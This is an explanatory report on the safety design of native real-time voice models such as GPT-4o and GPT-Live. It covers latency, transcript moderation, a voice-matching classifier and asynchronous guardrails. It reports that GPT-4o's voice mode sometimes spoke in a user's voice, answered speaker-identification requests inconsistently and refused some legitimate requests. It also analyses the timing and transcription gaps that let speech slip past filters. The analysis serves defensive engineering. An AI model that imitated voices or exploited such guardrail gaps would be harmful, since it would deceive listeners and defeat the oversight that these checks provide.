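# Native real-time audio models and the safety checks they need

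## How voice systems moved from three models to one

The original voice mode of ChatGPT used three models in a row: speech recognition (ASR) turned the user's speech into text, a text language model wrote a reply, and speech synthesis (TTS) read the reply aloud. Engineers call this arrangement a cascaded pipeline. A native audio model takes in audio and produces audio without first converting the input to text. The newest native models are also full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time, with no fixed turns.

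The change matters for safety because in a cascaded pipeline every request and reply exists as text before it goes any further, and companies already had software for inspecting text. With a native audio model, that text isn't guaranteed to exist. Its developer has to choose what a safety check will inspect instead (the sound, a transcript from a separate recogniser, or signals from inside the model) and find out whether the check can finish before the user has heard the answer.

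### One request through three designs

A user might ask, "How many of these tablets can I take at once?" in a shaking voice, pausing for half a second before "at once."

In a cascaded pipeline, a voice activity detector, a small program that tells speech from silence, first determines when the user has finished. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that older pipelines ended the turn after about 300 milliseconds of silence. That rule would cut this user off at the pause. If the detector waits longer, the recogniser produces a written transcript of the whole question. A text filter can check the transcript before the language model receives it, and a second filter can check the model's written reply before synthesis. Each check adds delay. Neither filter can detect the shaking voice, because the recogniser passes on only the words.

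Real cascades often start one stage before the previous one has finished. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a test framework for spoken dialogue systems, describes streaming cascades that feed unfinished recognition results to the language model and convert the reply to speech piece by piece. Developers can still hold text for checking before it reaches the language model and again before it becomes speech, but a filter at either point has only part of a sentence to check unless they accept more delay.

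A turn-based native model answers only after a detector signals that the user's turn has ended, and it receives the audio of that turn all at once. A safety check can still hold the request at that point, but the request is audio, so the check needs its own speech recogniser or a classifier that works on sound. Checking the output is harder because a system that begins to answer within a third of a second has almost certainly not finished generating the answer. A check on the complete reply would have to hold back speech that the system could already be playing.

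A full-duplex model receives a request in pieces. *D2* (2026), a paper on converting turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones, writes a dialogue as a sequence of units (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), where Xᵢ is the user's audio in unit i and Yᵢ is the model's output, with all earlier units as context. Xᵢ is a complete user turn for a turn-based model but only a short chunk for a full-duplex one, down to 80–100 milliseconds in *D2*. If the question about the tablets takes four seconds, it is one unit for the turn-based model and fifty units of 80 milliseconds for the full-duplex one. During any of the fifty, the model may stay silent, say "mhmm" or start to answer, so it may already be answering before a check that needs the whole question can run.

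A full-duplex system can still have one text checkpoint. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, the voice model delegates harder tasks to another model while it continues the conversation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a version for developers in which that second model can be an ordinary text model. Delegated questions then reach it as text, which a text filter can check as before, but anything the voice model answers itself bypasses that filter.

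Systems labeled "full-duplex" work in different ways. *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (2025), a survey, separates models that process audio in both directions at once from "pseudo-full-duplex" ones that switch rapidly between listening and speaking. Lu and colleagues sort systems by where the decision to speak or yield is made: in a module outside the language model, in a small predictor attached to the model's internal state, or in the stream of output tokens. They also define a fourth level, a shared internal representation of both speakers, but found no published system that has it. Where the decision is made probably matters for safety engineering too. If an outside module can silence the model, a guardrail can use that module to stop speech. If the decision is made in the output tokens, an external guardrail can still cut the audio or intervene in generation, but it has no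 separate turn controller to use.

### How sound enters and leaves a language model

A language model operates on sequences. For text, these are sequences of tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. For audio, a neural network called an audio encoder turns the waveform into a more compact description. It first divides the signal into frames, usually tens of milliseconds long. Designs differ after this step.

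In the continuous route, the encoder outputs a list of numbers for each frame, and a small network called the projector converts the list into the form the language model uses internally. Lu and colleagues name LLaMA-Omni as the standard example and note that this route keeps more acoustic detail but needs special handling on the input side. In the discrete route, a tokeniser replaces each frame with one or more integers from a fixed codebook. The language model can then predict audio tokens exactly as it predicts text tokens, which is why most developers have chosen this route.

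The tokeniser determines what the tokens preserve, and Lu and colleagues trace three generations of tokenisers. The first, from around 2020 and 2021, clustered the internal states of speech encoders at 25 to 50 frames per second. These tokens keep what someone said but lose the speaker's identity and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). The second generation came from audio compression. A typical codec produces 75 frames per second with eight tokens in each. It reproduces a voice faithfully, but its tokens capture meaning poorly, so language models trained on them perform worse.

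The third generation encodes meaning first, then acoustic detail. Mimi, the codec in the research model Moshi, produces 12.5 frames per second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. Each frame yields eight tokens. The first carries mostly meaning and behaves roughly like a text token, while the other seven carry the remaining acoustic detail. Ten seconds of speech become 125 frames, or 1,000 tokens. At Mimi's rate of 1.1 kilobits per second, each token holds about 11 bits, so it can take one of about 2,000 values.

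A model or safety classifier built on first-generation tokens takes in audio but gets little information that would help it tell a child's voice from an adult's. Knowing that a safety check works on audio is therefore not enough to judge it. Its evaluators also need to know which encoder produces its input.

Speech output follows roughly the reverse path. The language model predicts audio tokens, and a decoder turns them back into a waveform, chunk by chunk, while the model predicts the next ones. Kimi-Audio, however, uses a different kind of generator for the last step, and SALMONN-omni uses no audio codec. In hybrid systems, of which Moshi is the best known, the model predicts text tokens first and then audio tokens conditioned on that text. A hybrid native model therefore contains words, slightly ahead of the sound, that a safety check can read.

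### Why developers made the change

People reply to each other quickly in conversation. In the review *Timing in Conversation*, Meyer (2023) reports that the most common gap between speakers is around 200 milliseconds, and that a study of yes/no questions in ten languages found median gaps between 0 and 300 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development*, a later review, cites an analysis of 24 languages with an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. In the laboratory, however, people need 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object. According to Meyer, people can reply faster in conversation because they start planning before the other person finishes, which carries some risk. A machine that starts processing only after the speaker finishes cannot save time this way. A safety check meant to keep pace with conversation must likewise either wait for the full sentence or judge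 part of it.

The cascades fell far short of this standard. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) compared the average response times of its old three-model voice mode with those of the new GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and sound. Those figures are now out of date, and the best public comparison of current systems comes from Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026). Agora sells real-time network services and discloses this interest. Its engineers played recorded English speech to one iPhone through an artificial mouth, thirty times per condition, and timed the replies from the waveforms. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (December 2026) gives the newest company figure. *Stuck at 2.3s p50 after weeks of tuning*, a developer's forum post from May 2026, gives one anecdotal figure for a current cascade.

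| What answers | Time to respond | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | about 200 ms (most common gap) | Meyer |
| ChatGPT cascade with GPT-3.5 (history) | 2.8 s on average | OpenAI, May 2024 |
| ChatGPT cascade with GPT-4 (history) | 5.4 s on average | OpenAI, May 2024 |
| GPT-4o, native and turn-based (history) | 320 ms on average, 232 ms at best | OpenAI, May 2024 |
| ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode, cascade | about 5 s | Agora, July 2026 |
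| ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode, native and turn-based | about 1.3 s (median) | Agora, July 2026 |
| GPT-Live-1, native and full-duplex | about 1.1 s (median) | Agora, July 2026 |
| One developer's cascade | 2.3 s (median) | *Stuck at 2.3s p50 after weeks of tuning* |
| Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 s | Google, December 2026 |

The times in the table aren't directly comparable. Agora's include delays from the phone, the network and playback, and the companies don't say what theirs include. This may explain much of the gap between 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o and 1.3 seconds for Advanced Voice Mode, which replaced the cascade in ChatGPT. Agora also measured only up to the first audible sound, which with GPT-Live can be a phrase like "let me check that" before the actual answer. Going full-duplex cut the median response time by only 205 milliseconds, but it made response times much more consistent. One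 in ten Advanced Voice Mode replies took more than 2.3 seconds, while the slowest tenth of GPT-Live's replies started at only about 0.1 seconds above its median.

These response times limit how long a safety check can take without causing a noticeable delay. If a check held up the reply for half a second, it would add a tenth to the wait in a five-second cascade, and hardly anyone would notice. Added to Google's 0.39 seconds, the same check would more than double the wait and undo most of the speed improvement the company has just announced. Asynchronous checks are appealing because they run alongside the conversation without delaying it, though their results may arrive late.

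Besides speed, developers wanted models to handle paralinguistic information, which is everything a voice conveys beyond its words, such as emotion, age, identity and emphasis. OpenAI said that in its old pipeline, GPT-4 could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and could not produce laughter, singing or emotion. A native model can take in and produce all of these, but its control over the voice also creates a new safety risk. A conventional synthesiser reads in a voice that its developer picked, so a filter on the words covers most of what can go wrong. When the model shapes the voice as well, it can produce a harmful voice-content combination, where the risk arises only from certain words in a certain voice, such as sexual content in a child's voice. Checking a transcript is not enough to detect this risk, because a transcript records the words but not the voice.

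Turn-taking was also clumsy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that its turn-based models could mistake a brief pause or a background noise for the end of a turn. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that a turn detector cuts the user off if it responds too early and delays the reply if it responds too late. They removed the detector from GPT-Live's audio path. In the spring of 2026, *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), a study of entries to a research challenge, found that most end-to-end systems still relied on extra modules such as voice activity detection.

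Agora's measurements suggest that the new design behaves differently, though not better in every respect. When its engineers played background speech while the assistant was talking, the cascade stopped for all thirty samples, Advanced Voice Mode for twenty and GPT-Live for none. When a user interrupted, GPT-Live took about 1.4 seconds to fall silent, roughly half a second longer than Advanced Voice Mode. In a noisy room where nobody had addressed it, GPT-Live answered background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second windows, which the older modes never did. These figures are rough because they come from thirty trials on one device. The interruption delay matters for safety because a guardrail's stop command will meet some of the same network and playback delay as a user's interruption. The replies to background voices matter because any check that holds the user responsible for a sentence must first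 establish that the user, and not a bystander, spoke it.

### Where the products stand in late 2026

Native audio is now the default in the largest consumer product that publishes figures. OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT in July 2026 and said that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, a count that includes plain dictation. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, has been available to paying subscribers since 15 October and to developers since 19 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*. The free tier gets a lighter version called Quip, as kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* reports. Developers have also had another line of speech-to-speech models. OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026 alongside a separate streaming transcriber, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level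 reasoning to real-time conversations* reports.

Google put Gemini 4 Live into the Gemini app in December 2026 and began rolling it out in Search. Newsbricks' *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking Debuts With Advanced Voice* describes its predecessor as a native-audio model. In announcing Gemini 4 Live, Google gave its latency, voices and benchmark scores but not its architecture, and speed alone does not prove that the model is full-duplex.

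Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* called the cascade the most common approach to voice agents in November 2025, and companies such as ElevenLabs still sell systems that keep text in the middle. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* describes cascades as transparent and modular, with the drawback that an error in one stage spreads to the next. A cascade can also be full-duplex. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), a French-language benchmark, lists cascaded and speech-to-speech systems as the two families of full-duplex design. Whether a system takes turns is therefore separate from whether it keeps text in the middle, and a buyer who cares about filtering should ask about both.

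### Guardrails, filters and monitoring

A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can block, change or stop an input or output while the system runs. A content filter is a guardrail that sorts text or sound into categories, such as violence or sexual content, and lets it pass or holds it back. A guardrail can also work without using the meaning of the words, for example by comparing the assistant's voice with the voice its developer chose. Monitoring means recording and reviewing conversations, during or after the event, to find abuse or failures. It may lead to a suspended account or a better filter later, but it does not by itself stop a sentence from reaching the listener.

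OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the launch, separates checks that can steer or interrupt a reply or end the call from an infrastructure for monitoring, review and enforcement, which measures how common abuse is. It later blurs this distinction by mentioning "automated monitors" that may interrupt and end a call about biological or chemical dangers. These monitors are guardrails because they can end a call. The model's own training to respond safely is neither a guardrail nor monitoring, since it changes the model and adds no check outside it.

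A safety check can run asynchronously and still be a guardrail. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes GPT-Live's checks as running alongside the conversation. They are guardrails because they can act on the call while it lasts. The more words the user has heard before a verdict arrives, the less the check can prevent.

### What "bypassing text" can mean

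The common claim that native audio models bypass text can mean three different things, and each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. People often conclude from it that text filters no longer work on these models.

The claim that single-model voice systems contain no text at all is doubtful for the leading products. OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 natively supplies developers with transcripts of the user's speech and the text of its own responses. Some research designs do come close to having no text. *D2* treats text tokens in the model's output as optional, so a model of this kind can go from sound to sound. Even then, a developer can get text by running a separate recogniser on the incoming and outgoing audio, though this adds errors and delay.

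Text can exist alongside a native audio model without controlling its answer. In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, so changing the transcript changes the reply. A native model takes in the audio directly, so changing a transcript from a separate recogniser does not affect the reply. The recogniser may also write "fifteen" where the model processed "fifty", in which case a filter that reads the transcript approves a request the user did not make. Blocking the transcript does not stop the reply unless the developer has also connected the filter to the audio. Whether output text controls the speech depends on the design. In a hybrid like Moshi, the text steers the speech that follows it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true of GPT-Live, because The Batch listed architecture details among the things OpenAI had not disclosed at launch, and the existence of response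 text does not show whether it was generated before or after the sound.

Text can also be accurate but arrive too late. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of ChatGPT, including its display, analytics and some of its safety infrastructure, are still built for conversations in separate messages. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing signals to build messages out of the continuous audio. The newest message is provisional, and its text, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. The server finalises a message only when one party has spoken long enough to make the attribution reliable. Uberti and Malkani don't say which safety systems wait for the final version. Any system that waits will check the assistant's reply after the user has heard at least part of it. A system that uses provisional text can act sooner, but the words or the speaker they are attributed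 to may change after it has made its decision.

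## GPT-4o's voice mode: the first safeguards for a mass-market native model

When OpenAI replaced the cascade in ChatGPT with GPT-4o, it lost the points between stages where a text filter used to sit. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the safeguards that Advanced Voice Mode had in August 2024, when only a limited group of users had access. OpenAI has since replaced this voice mode, but the card is still worth reading because it lists the new risks of voice and pairs each with a countermeasure.

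Some of these measures are inside the model, and the others are guardrails. In post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches an already capable model how to behave, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse certain requests or hedge its answers.

| Risk | Measure inside the model | Guardrail outside the model | The guardrail works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Training on replies in the approved voice | Classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice | Sound |
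| Identifying a speaker by voice | Training to refuse | None described | – |
| Inferring traits from a voice | Training to refuse or hedge | None described | – |
| Disallowed content, such as instructions for a crime | Refusals learned from text | Moderation model on transcripts of both sides | Words |
| Erotic or violent speech | None described | Moderation model on the transcript of the user's side | Words |
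| Copyrighted material, including music | Training to refuse, and an instruction not to sing | Adapted text filters and a music detector | Words and sound |

More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for failures from March to June 2024. The first three of the four test phases ran in an internal tool. Only the last used the iPhone app and real-time conversations, so the testers had less time with the product in the form users would get.

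### Answering in the user's own voice

In one test recording that OpenAI published with the card, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice that resembles the tester's. OpenAI classes this as unauthorised voice generation and says it saw only rare instances. The category also covers deliberate misuse, such as uploading a clip of another person and having the model speak in that person's voice to commit fraud.

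A cascade with a fixed synthetic voice can't fail in this way, because its synthesiser never receives the user's audio. GPT-4o does receive it, and also takes its own voice from a sample in the system message, which holds the instructions for a conversation. During post-training, OpenAI gave the model example replies in the sampled voice. The input therefore contains two voices, and in the recording the model most likely continued in the wrong one. OpenAI doesn't fully explain the failure, but it linked some cases to very short and often inaudible user messages, which a cough or car noise can produce. It adds that voice conversations have more turns than text ones and that more of those turns are cut off or malformed.

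Training alone did not remove the fault, so OpenAI built a separate output classifier. The user picks a preset voice from a list, which had four options at the time according to heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*. While GPT-4o generates speech, the classifier repeatedly checks whether the voice still matches that choice. If it doesn't, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. The check doesn't require a transcript or a stored sample of the user's voice. Not needing a stored sample is convenient because some laws restrict voiceprints.

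| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it caught, was 100% on OpenAI's test set. The set included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from its input, and various human recordings. OpenAI says the classifier catches 100% of "meaningful deviations," but it doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of samples. Slight drift from the preset voice may not have counted.

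Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, so about 4 in 100 alarms in English were false. This figure is harder to apply to live use, because precision depends on how common the fault is. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier raised a false alarm in about 4% of the normal conversations. If only one live conversation in a thousand had a wrong voice, the same classifier would end about 42 normal conversations for every real case. OpenAI does not publish the test mix, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the published precision. It was probably much lower than 4%, because OpenAI is unlikely to have released a product that wrongly ended that many normal conversations.

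OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier ended more non-English conversations than necessary, which the one-point gap in precision barely reflects. The non-English figure comes from a sample across roughly the 20 most-spoken languages. OpenAI notes that performance will vary among them, so a bad result in one language could be hidden by the average.

The card also doesn't specify how much speech the classifier needs before it can recognise a voice, or whether the user hears that speech. If the model generates speech faster than the app plays it, the classifier might stop the wrong voice before the user hears it. Otherwise, the user hears a fragment before the call ends.

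### Recognising people and judging them by their voices

A native model can also pick up things about the user that a transcript leaves out. OpenAI worried that GPT-4o could harm privacy and enable surveillance if it identified people by their voices, so it trained the model to refuse. The model may still use the words themselves to answer. If a random person says "four score and seven years ago" and the user asks who is speaking, the model should name Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

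In OpenAI's tests, the rate of correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the deployed version. The rate of correct answers to permitted requests rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the deployed version still turned down about one legitimate request in six.

OpenAI treated questions about a speaker's traits differently depending on whether a voice can plausibly reveal the answer. The model should refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence, religion or race, but it should give a hedged answer about accent, such as that the speaker sounds British. The deployed model handled 84% of such test questions correctly, up from 60%.

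These are the weakest protections in the card, because no outside check backs them up. A text filter on the reply would not help much with speaker identification. It could detect a name in the transcript, but not whether the model got it from the voice or from something the speaker had said.

Independent results support the concern. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the model refused almost every request to classify a speaker's age or gender. When asked whether recordings came from the same speaker, however, it tended to refuse one version of the task and answer another that was essentially identical. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions made the difference. *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could still recognise speakers by voice after post-training had taught it to refuse, and that it did not always refuse. OpenAI's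 score of 0.98 applies only to requests like those in its own test.

### Moderating the transcript

To catch harmful content, OpenAI transcribed the user's speech and the model's reply, ran its existing text moderation model on both transcripts, and blocked the reply if the result was harmful. According to the card's summary table, this applied only to "certain high-severity categories." For anything milder, the product depended on the model's own refusals.

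OpenAI applied a stricter rule to erotic and violent speech because it thought such content could be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing. The moderation model checked the transcript of the user's request and blocked the reply if the request was erotic or violent. This was fast because in a turn-based system the request is complete before the reply begins. But this filter didn't check the reply itself, so if an innocent question led to an erotic answer, only the model's training and the high-severity check on the output transcript could stop it.

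OpenAI states in a footnote that it did not design these measures for non-verbal sounds, such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots, though it had some evidence that GPT-4o refuses to produce sound effects in general. The lack of safeguards designed for non-verbal sounds is a large gap for a product whose selling point was an expressive voice, and it results directly from the choice to moderate words.

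OpenAI published precision and recall for the voice classifier but not for the transcript moderation. It also didn't say how often the recogniser got words wrong or how much of a reply the user could hear before a block took effect.

### Text tests turned into speech

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o behaved as safely in speech as in text. It converted its existing sets of harmful and harmless written requests into audio with Voice Engine, its speech synthesis system, and played them to the model. It then transcribed the spoken replies and graded the transcripts with the rule-based classifier it used for text. For comparison, it also gave the model the requests in writing.

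OpenAI published two conflicting sets of results in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The web version and the PDF's appendix give higher scores than the PDF's main text, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

| Share of test requests | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Reply was safe (web version, PDF appendix) | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Reply was safe (PDF main text) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Harmless request got an answer (web version, PDF appendix) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
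| Harmless request got an answer (PDF main text) | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The two sets differ on which format was safer. Audio did slightly better than text in the higher set, but in the lower set 7% of audio replies were unsafe, compared with 5% of text replies. Both sets fit OpenAI's general conclusion that refusals learned from text carried over to speech, since the gap never exceeds two points. But without sample sizes, nobody can tell whether a gap of that size is meaningful. It is also unclear how often the voice model gave an unsafe reply, since the rate is close to zero in one set and 7% in the other.

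The appendix also splits the results by category. For sexual content involving minors, 98% of replies were safe in both formats. The biggest difference was in non-violent crime, where the model scored 0.97 in text and 1.0 in audio.

These numbers cover less than "audio safety" suggests, because the grader assessed only the words. If the model had spoken harmless words in a menacing or sexual tone, the test would have recorded the reply as safe. OpenAI acknowledges that generated audio can contain things a transcript misses, such as background noise, sound effects or the wrong voice, and points to extra classifiers like the voice check as the remedy.

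Using synthetic voices as input has its own limits. Voice Engine could misread a request, so a failure might come from the synthesiser and not the model. Equations and code do not work well aloud, so OpenAI left such items out or rewrote them. It also accepts that clean synthetic speech may not resemble real use, with its varied intonation, background noise and overlapping speech.

OpenAI tested whether accent affected how GPT-4o followed its safety rules, using 27 English voices from speakers in a wide range of countries and three of its own preset voices. It found no difference, but it did not repeat the test in other languages.

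Noise and interruptions look more worrying. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behaviour became less reliable with poor audio, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted it, intentionally or not. These conditions are normal for a phone call in a kitchen or a car, so the scores in the table probably describe the model at its best. For GPT-Live in 2026, OpenAI added tests built on recordings that users had agreed to share.

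### Why the voice check had the easier job

The voice classifier has the best published results in the system card, but they don't show that software can police live audio well in general. The classifier only had to decide whether two samples of speech came from the same voice. OpenAI knew the correct voice in advance, so it could produce as many right and wrong examples as it needed and score each one unambiguously. The answer also doesn't depend on what the sentence means, what the user said earlier or who is listening.

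Harmful speech has no such reference sample, because the harm depends partly on who is listening. The same instructions about medicine could help a nurse and endanger a teenager in crisis. The voice classifier is meant only to prevent impersonation, so it would pass a recipe for a weapon read in an approved voice and fail a weather report in the user's own voice.

The system card describes transcript moderation, which checks the words, and a classifier, which checks the voice, but it describes no check on the combination of the two. If a preset voice took on a childlike or seductive tone but still counted as the same speaker, the classifier would presumably let it through, and the moderation model would flag it only if the words alone were bad enough.

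Testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and they feared that people would find these more convincing if the model spoke with emotion. OpenAI counted this among the problems for which its safeguards were undeveloped or unfinished. It also studied political persuasion with more than 3,800 people in the United States. AI-voiced clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. The published results are mildly reassuring about GPT-4o, but they do not isolate the effect of an emotional voice.

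In 2025 The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's voice mode still sometimes produced unrequested noises, background music and snippets that resembled advertisements. OpenAI had described a music filter a year earlier, so the filter either missed some cases or was designed to detect something more specific, such as recognisable songs.

### Replacement in 2026

ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model until July 2026, as Willison (2026) noted when OpenAI launched GPT-Live. The new model uses nine predefined voices. OpenAI says it has safeguards to stop GPT-Live from imitating a real person, but does not say whether the 2024 classifier is one of them. In red teaming without outside guardrails, OpenAI found that GPT-Live followed the company's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so training or design may have reduced the problem.

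OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the date for removing both Advanced Voice Mode and the older cascade from ChatGPT's voice settings, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026). By then almost all voice users had moved to GPT-Live. Advanced Voice Mode remains only for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them, and OpenAI has given no date for that.

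## OpenAI's Realtime API: transcripts that run beside the model

OpenAI ran the safeguards in ChatGPT's voice mode itself. A company that uses the Realtime API to build its own voice agent on OpenAI's native audio models, for example to take insurance claims by phone, has to build part of the protection. OpenAI can supply transcripts of both sides of the conversation. A separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech, and the model supplies the text of its own reply. A filter that checks either transcript can finish too late to stop the reply.

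The Realtime models are turn-based. GPT-Realtime-2 came out in May 2026, and OpenAI has since updated it to gpt-realtime-2.1, with a cheaper version called gpt-realtime-2.1-mini. According to OpenAI's *New Realtime models on the API*, the update handles letters and digits, silence, noise and interruptions better. OpenAI's main guide uses gpt-realtime-2.1 in its examples, but the manuals for its code library still use gpt-realtime-1.5, so a developer who copies a sample from them may run an older model.

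### One exchange, in order

With transcription switched on and the other settings left alone, an exchange runs as follows, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* and the API reference, OpenAI's *Realtime*:

1. The app streams the caller's audio to OpenAI's server in chunks, and the server collects them in a buffer.
2. A voice activity detector on the server decides that the caller has finished. One version goes by volume. Another also estimates from the caller's speech whether the sentence is complete, and waits longer after a trailing "uhhm."
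3. The server turns the buffered audio into a user message and adds it to the conversation.
4. The native model starts to answer from the audio. At the same time, the separate recogniser starts to write down what the caller said.
5. The server sends the reply in chunks of audio, along with chunks of its transcript.
6. The caller's finished transcript arrives at some point, which may be before or after the reply.

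The speech recogniser and the model start at the same time and run independently. A filter on the caller's words may therefore receive the transcript in time to stop the reply, or only after the caller has heard it. OpenAI doesn't say how often each happens.

Transcription of the caller's speech is also off by default, according to OpenAI. If a developer never turns it on, the voice agent still works, but there is no text of what callers say for an input filter to check.

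A developer can have the server prompt the model after a long silence. The server then adds the audio from that period to the conversation. OpenAI notes that this audio may contain speech the detector missed, and that the model may respond to it.

### A "rough guide" to what the model understood

A transcript can misstate the request even when it arrives early. OpenAI warns that the transcript may differ from the model's interpretation of the audio and "should be treated as a rough guide."

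OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives examples from an insurance agent. In one, the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident," while the model replied, "Got it, you had an auto accident." A filter that searches the transcript for "auto" would have missed a request that the model understood. In one test call, the recogniser dropped the words "this is important" from the end of a sentence, and in another it wrote an English-speaking caller's name in Arabic script. The two calls come from a demonstration, so they don't show how common such errors are.

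Such errors can make a filter approve a harmful request, or block a legitimate caller if the recogniser turns a harmless word into a forbidden one. A better filter fixes neither problem, because the error is already in the text it receives.

OpenAI's suggested remedy is to have the Realtime model write the transcript too. The app sends the same model a second request, asking it to transcribe the caller's last turn word for word, and keeps the result out of the conversation. The model can then use information from earlier in the call, such as a name the caller spelled out. In OpenAI's examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as the ordinary recogniser if the model processes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it processes the whole conversation.

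The second transcript is often better, but the model produces it in a separate run with different instructions. It can therefore contain new mistakes, and it doesn't record what the model understood the first time. In one of OpenAI's sample calls, the recogniser wrote "Hello" for the caller's first turn, while the Realtime model wrote "Hello. How can I help you today?" The usage figures for that request show that the model received no audio, so it had apparently made up the line, which sounds more like the assistant than the caller. OpenAI doesn't comment on this result, but it is a good reason not to assume that the more expensive transcript is the correct one.

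### Transcripts as evidence

A company may need to show later what a caller asked for and what the agent told them, for example in a dispute over a claim. A log of the caller's transcripts contains only the recogniser's output. The audio is better evidence, and the API lets a developer retrieve the server's noise-reduced copy, which is probably close to what the model received. OpenAI's JavaScript library leaves audio out of the local history unless the developer changes a setting. Storing audio also creates legal duties.

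The log of the agent's side has a different gap, which appears when a caller interrupts. The server generates audio faster than the app plays it, so the caller has heard only part of what the model produced. The unplayed part has to be removed from the conversation, or the model would continue as if the caller had heard it. The server can cut the audio at the right millisecond, but OpenAI says the model lacks the information to align text and audio precisely, so the server deletes that reply's transcript instead of shortening it.

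As a result, replies that somebody cut off have no final transcript, and these may well include the ones a caller later complains about. A guardrail that stops a reply probably leaves it without one too. A developer can save the fragments of text as they arrive, but they will include words the caller never heard. To establish what the caller heard, the developer also needs a record of how much audio the app played.

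### Checking the reply every 100 characters

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, includes output guardrails for voice. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes how they work in the JavaScript version. The developer writes a function that takes the text of the reply so far and returns yes or no. OpenAI's sample function only looks for the name "Dom," but a real one could send the text to a moderation model. The library runs the function every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. If it returns yes, the library cuts off the reply and notifies the app.

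The check is asynchronous, so the audio keeps playing while the function runs. OpenAI's justification is that a reply usually takes longer to speak than to generate, which "often lets the guardrail cut off unsafe output before the user hears it." It publishes no measurements to show how often. But the effect is easy to estimate with a few assumptions:

- The agent speaks 15 characters per second.
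- The model generates text four times as fast, at 60 characters per second.
- A check takes 0.5 seconds.
- Playback starts at the same moment as text generation, and a stop command takes effect at once.

The model has produced the first 100 characters after 100 / 60 = 1.67 seconds. The check returns its result half a second later, at 2.17 seconds. By then the caller has heard 2.17 seconds of speech, or about 33 characters (2.17 × 15). "Take two of the white tablets now" has 33 characters, so a complete and dangerous instruction can reach the caller before the first result.

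The general formula is

characters heard = s × (N / g + c)

where s is the speaking rate, N the number of characters between checks, g the rate at which text appears and c the duration of a check. If text appears only at speaking pace, g equals s. The caller then hears all 100 characters before the check even starts, and about eight more while it runs.

| When the guardrail runs | Heard before the first verdict, text at 4× speaking pace | Heard before the first verdict, text at speaking pace |
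|---|---|---|
| Every 100 characters (default) | about 33 characters | about 108 characters |
| Every 500 characters | about 133 characters | about 508 characters |
| Only at the end of a 600-character reply | about 158 characters | the whole reply |

If the model generates text four times as fast as it speaks, the caller can hear unsafe text before the guardrail catches it only at the start of the reply. The second check covers characters 101 to 200 and finishes when the caller has heard only about 58 characters, so the guardrail can stop that text before it is heard. If the model generates text at speaking pace, every check finishes after the caller has heard the text. How much faster the model generates text than it speaks therefore matters more than how often the guardrail runs. OpenAI states that the server produces audio faster than real time but doesn't say how much faster.

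A developer can shorten the interval to 20 characters, so that the caller would hear about 13 before the first verdict. But the library would then start three checks per second, each with less text to judge, and judging so little text is hard even for classifiers built for unfinished sentences. However short the interval, the caller still hears seven or eight characters during the half-second check.

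Real stop commands also take time. In Agora's tests, ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode took roughly 0.9 seconds to stop speaking after an interruption. That figure comes from a different product and includes the time it took to notice the interruption, so it is probably too high for a guardrail. If it did apply, the caller would hear another 13 or 14 characters.

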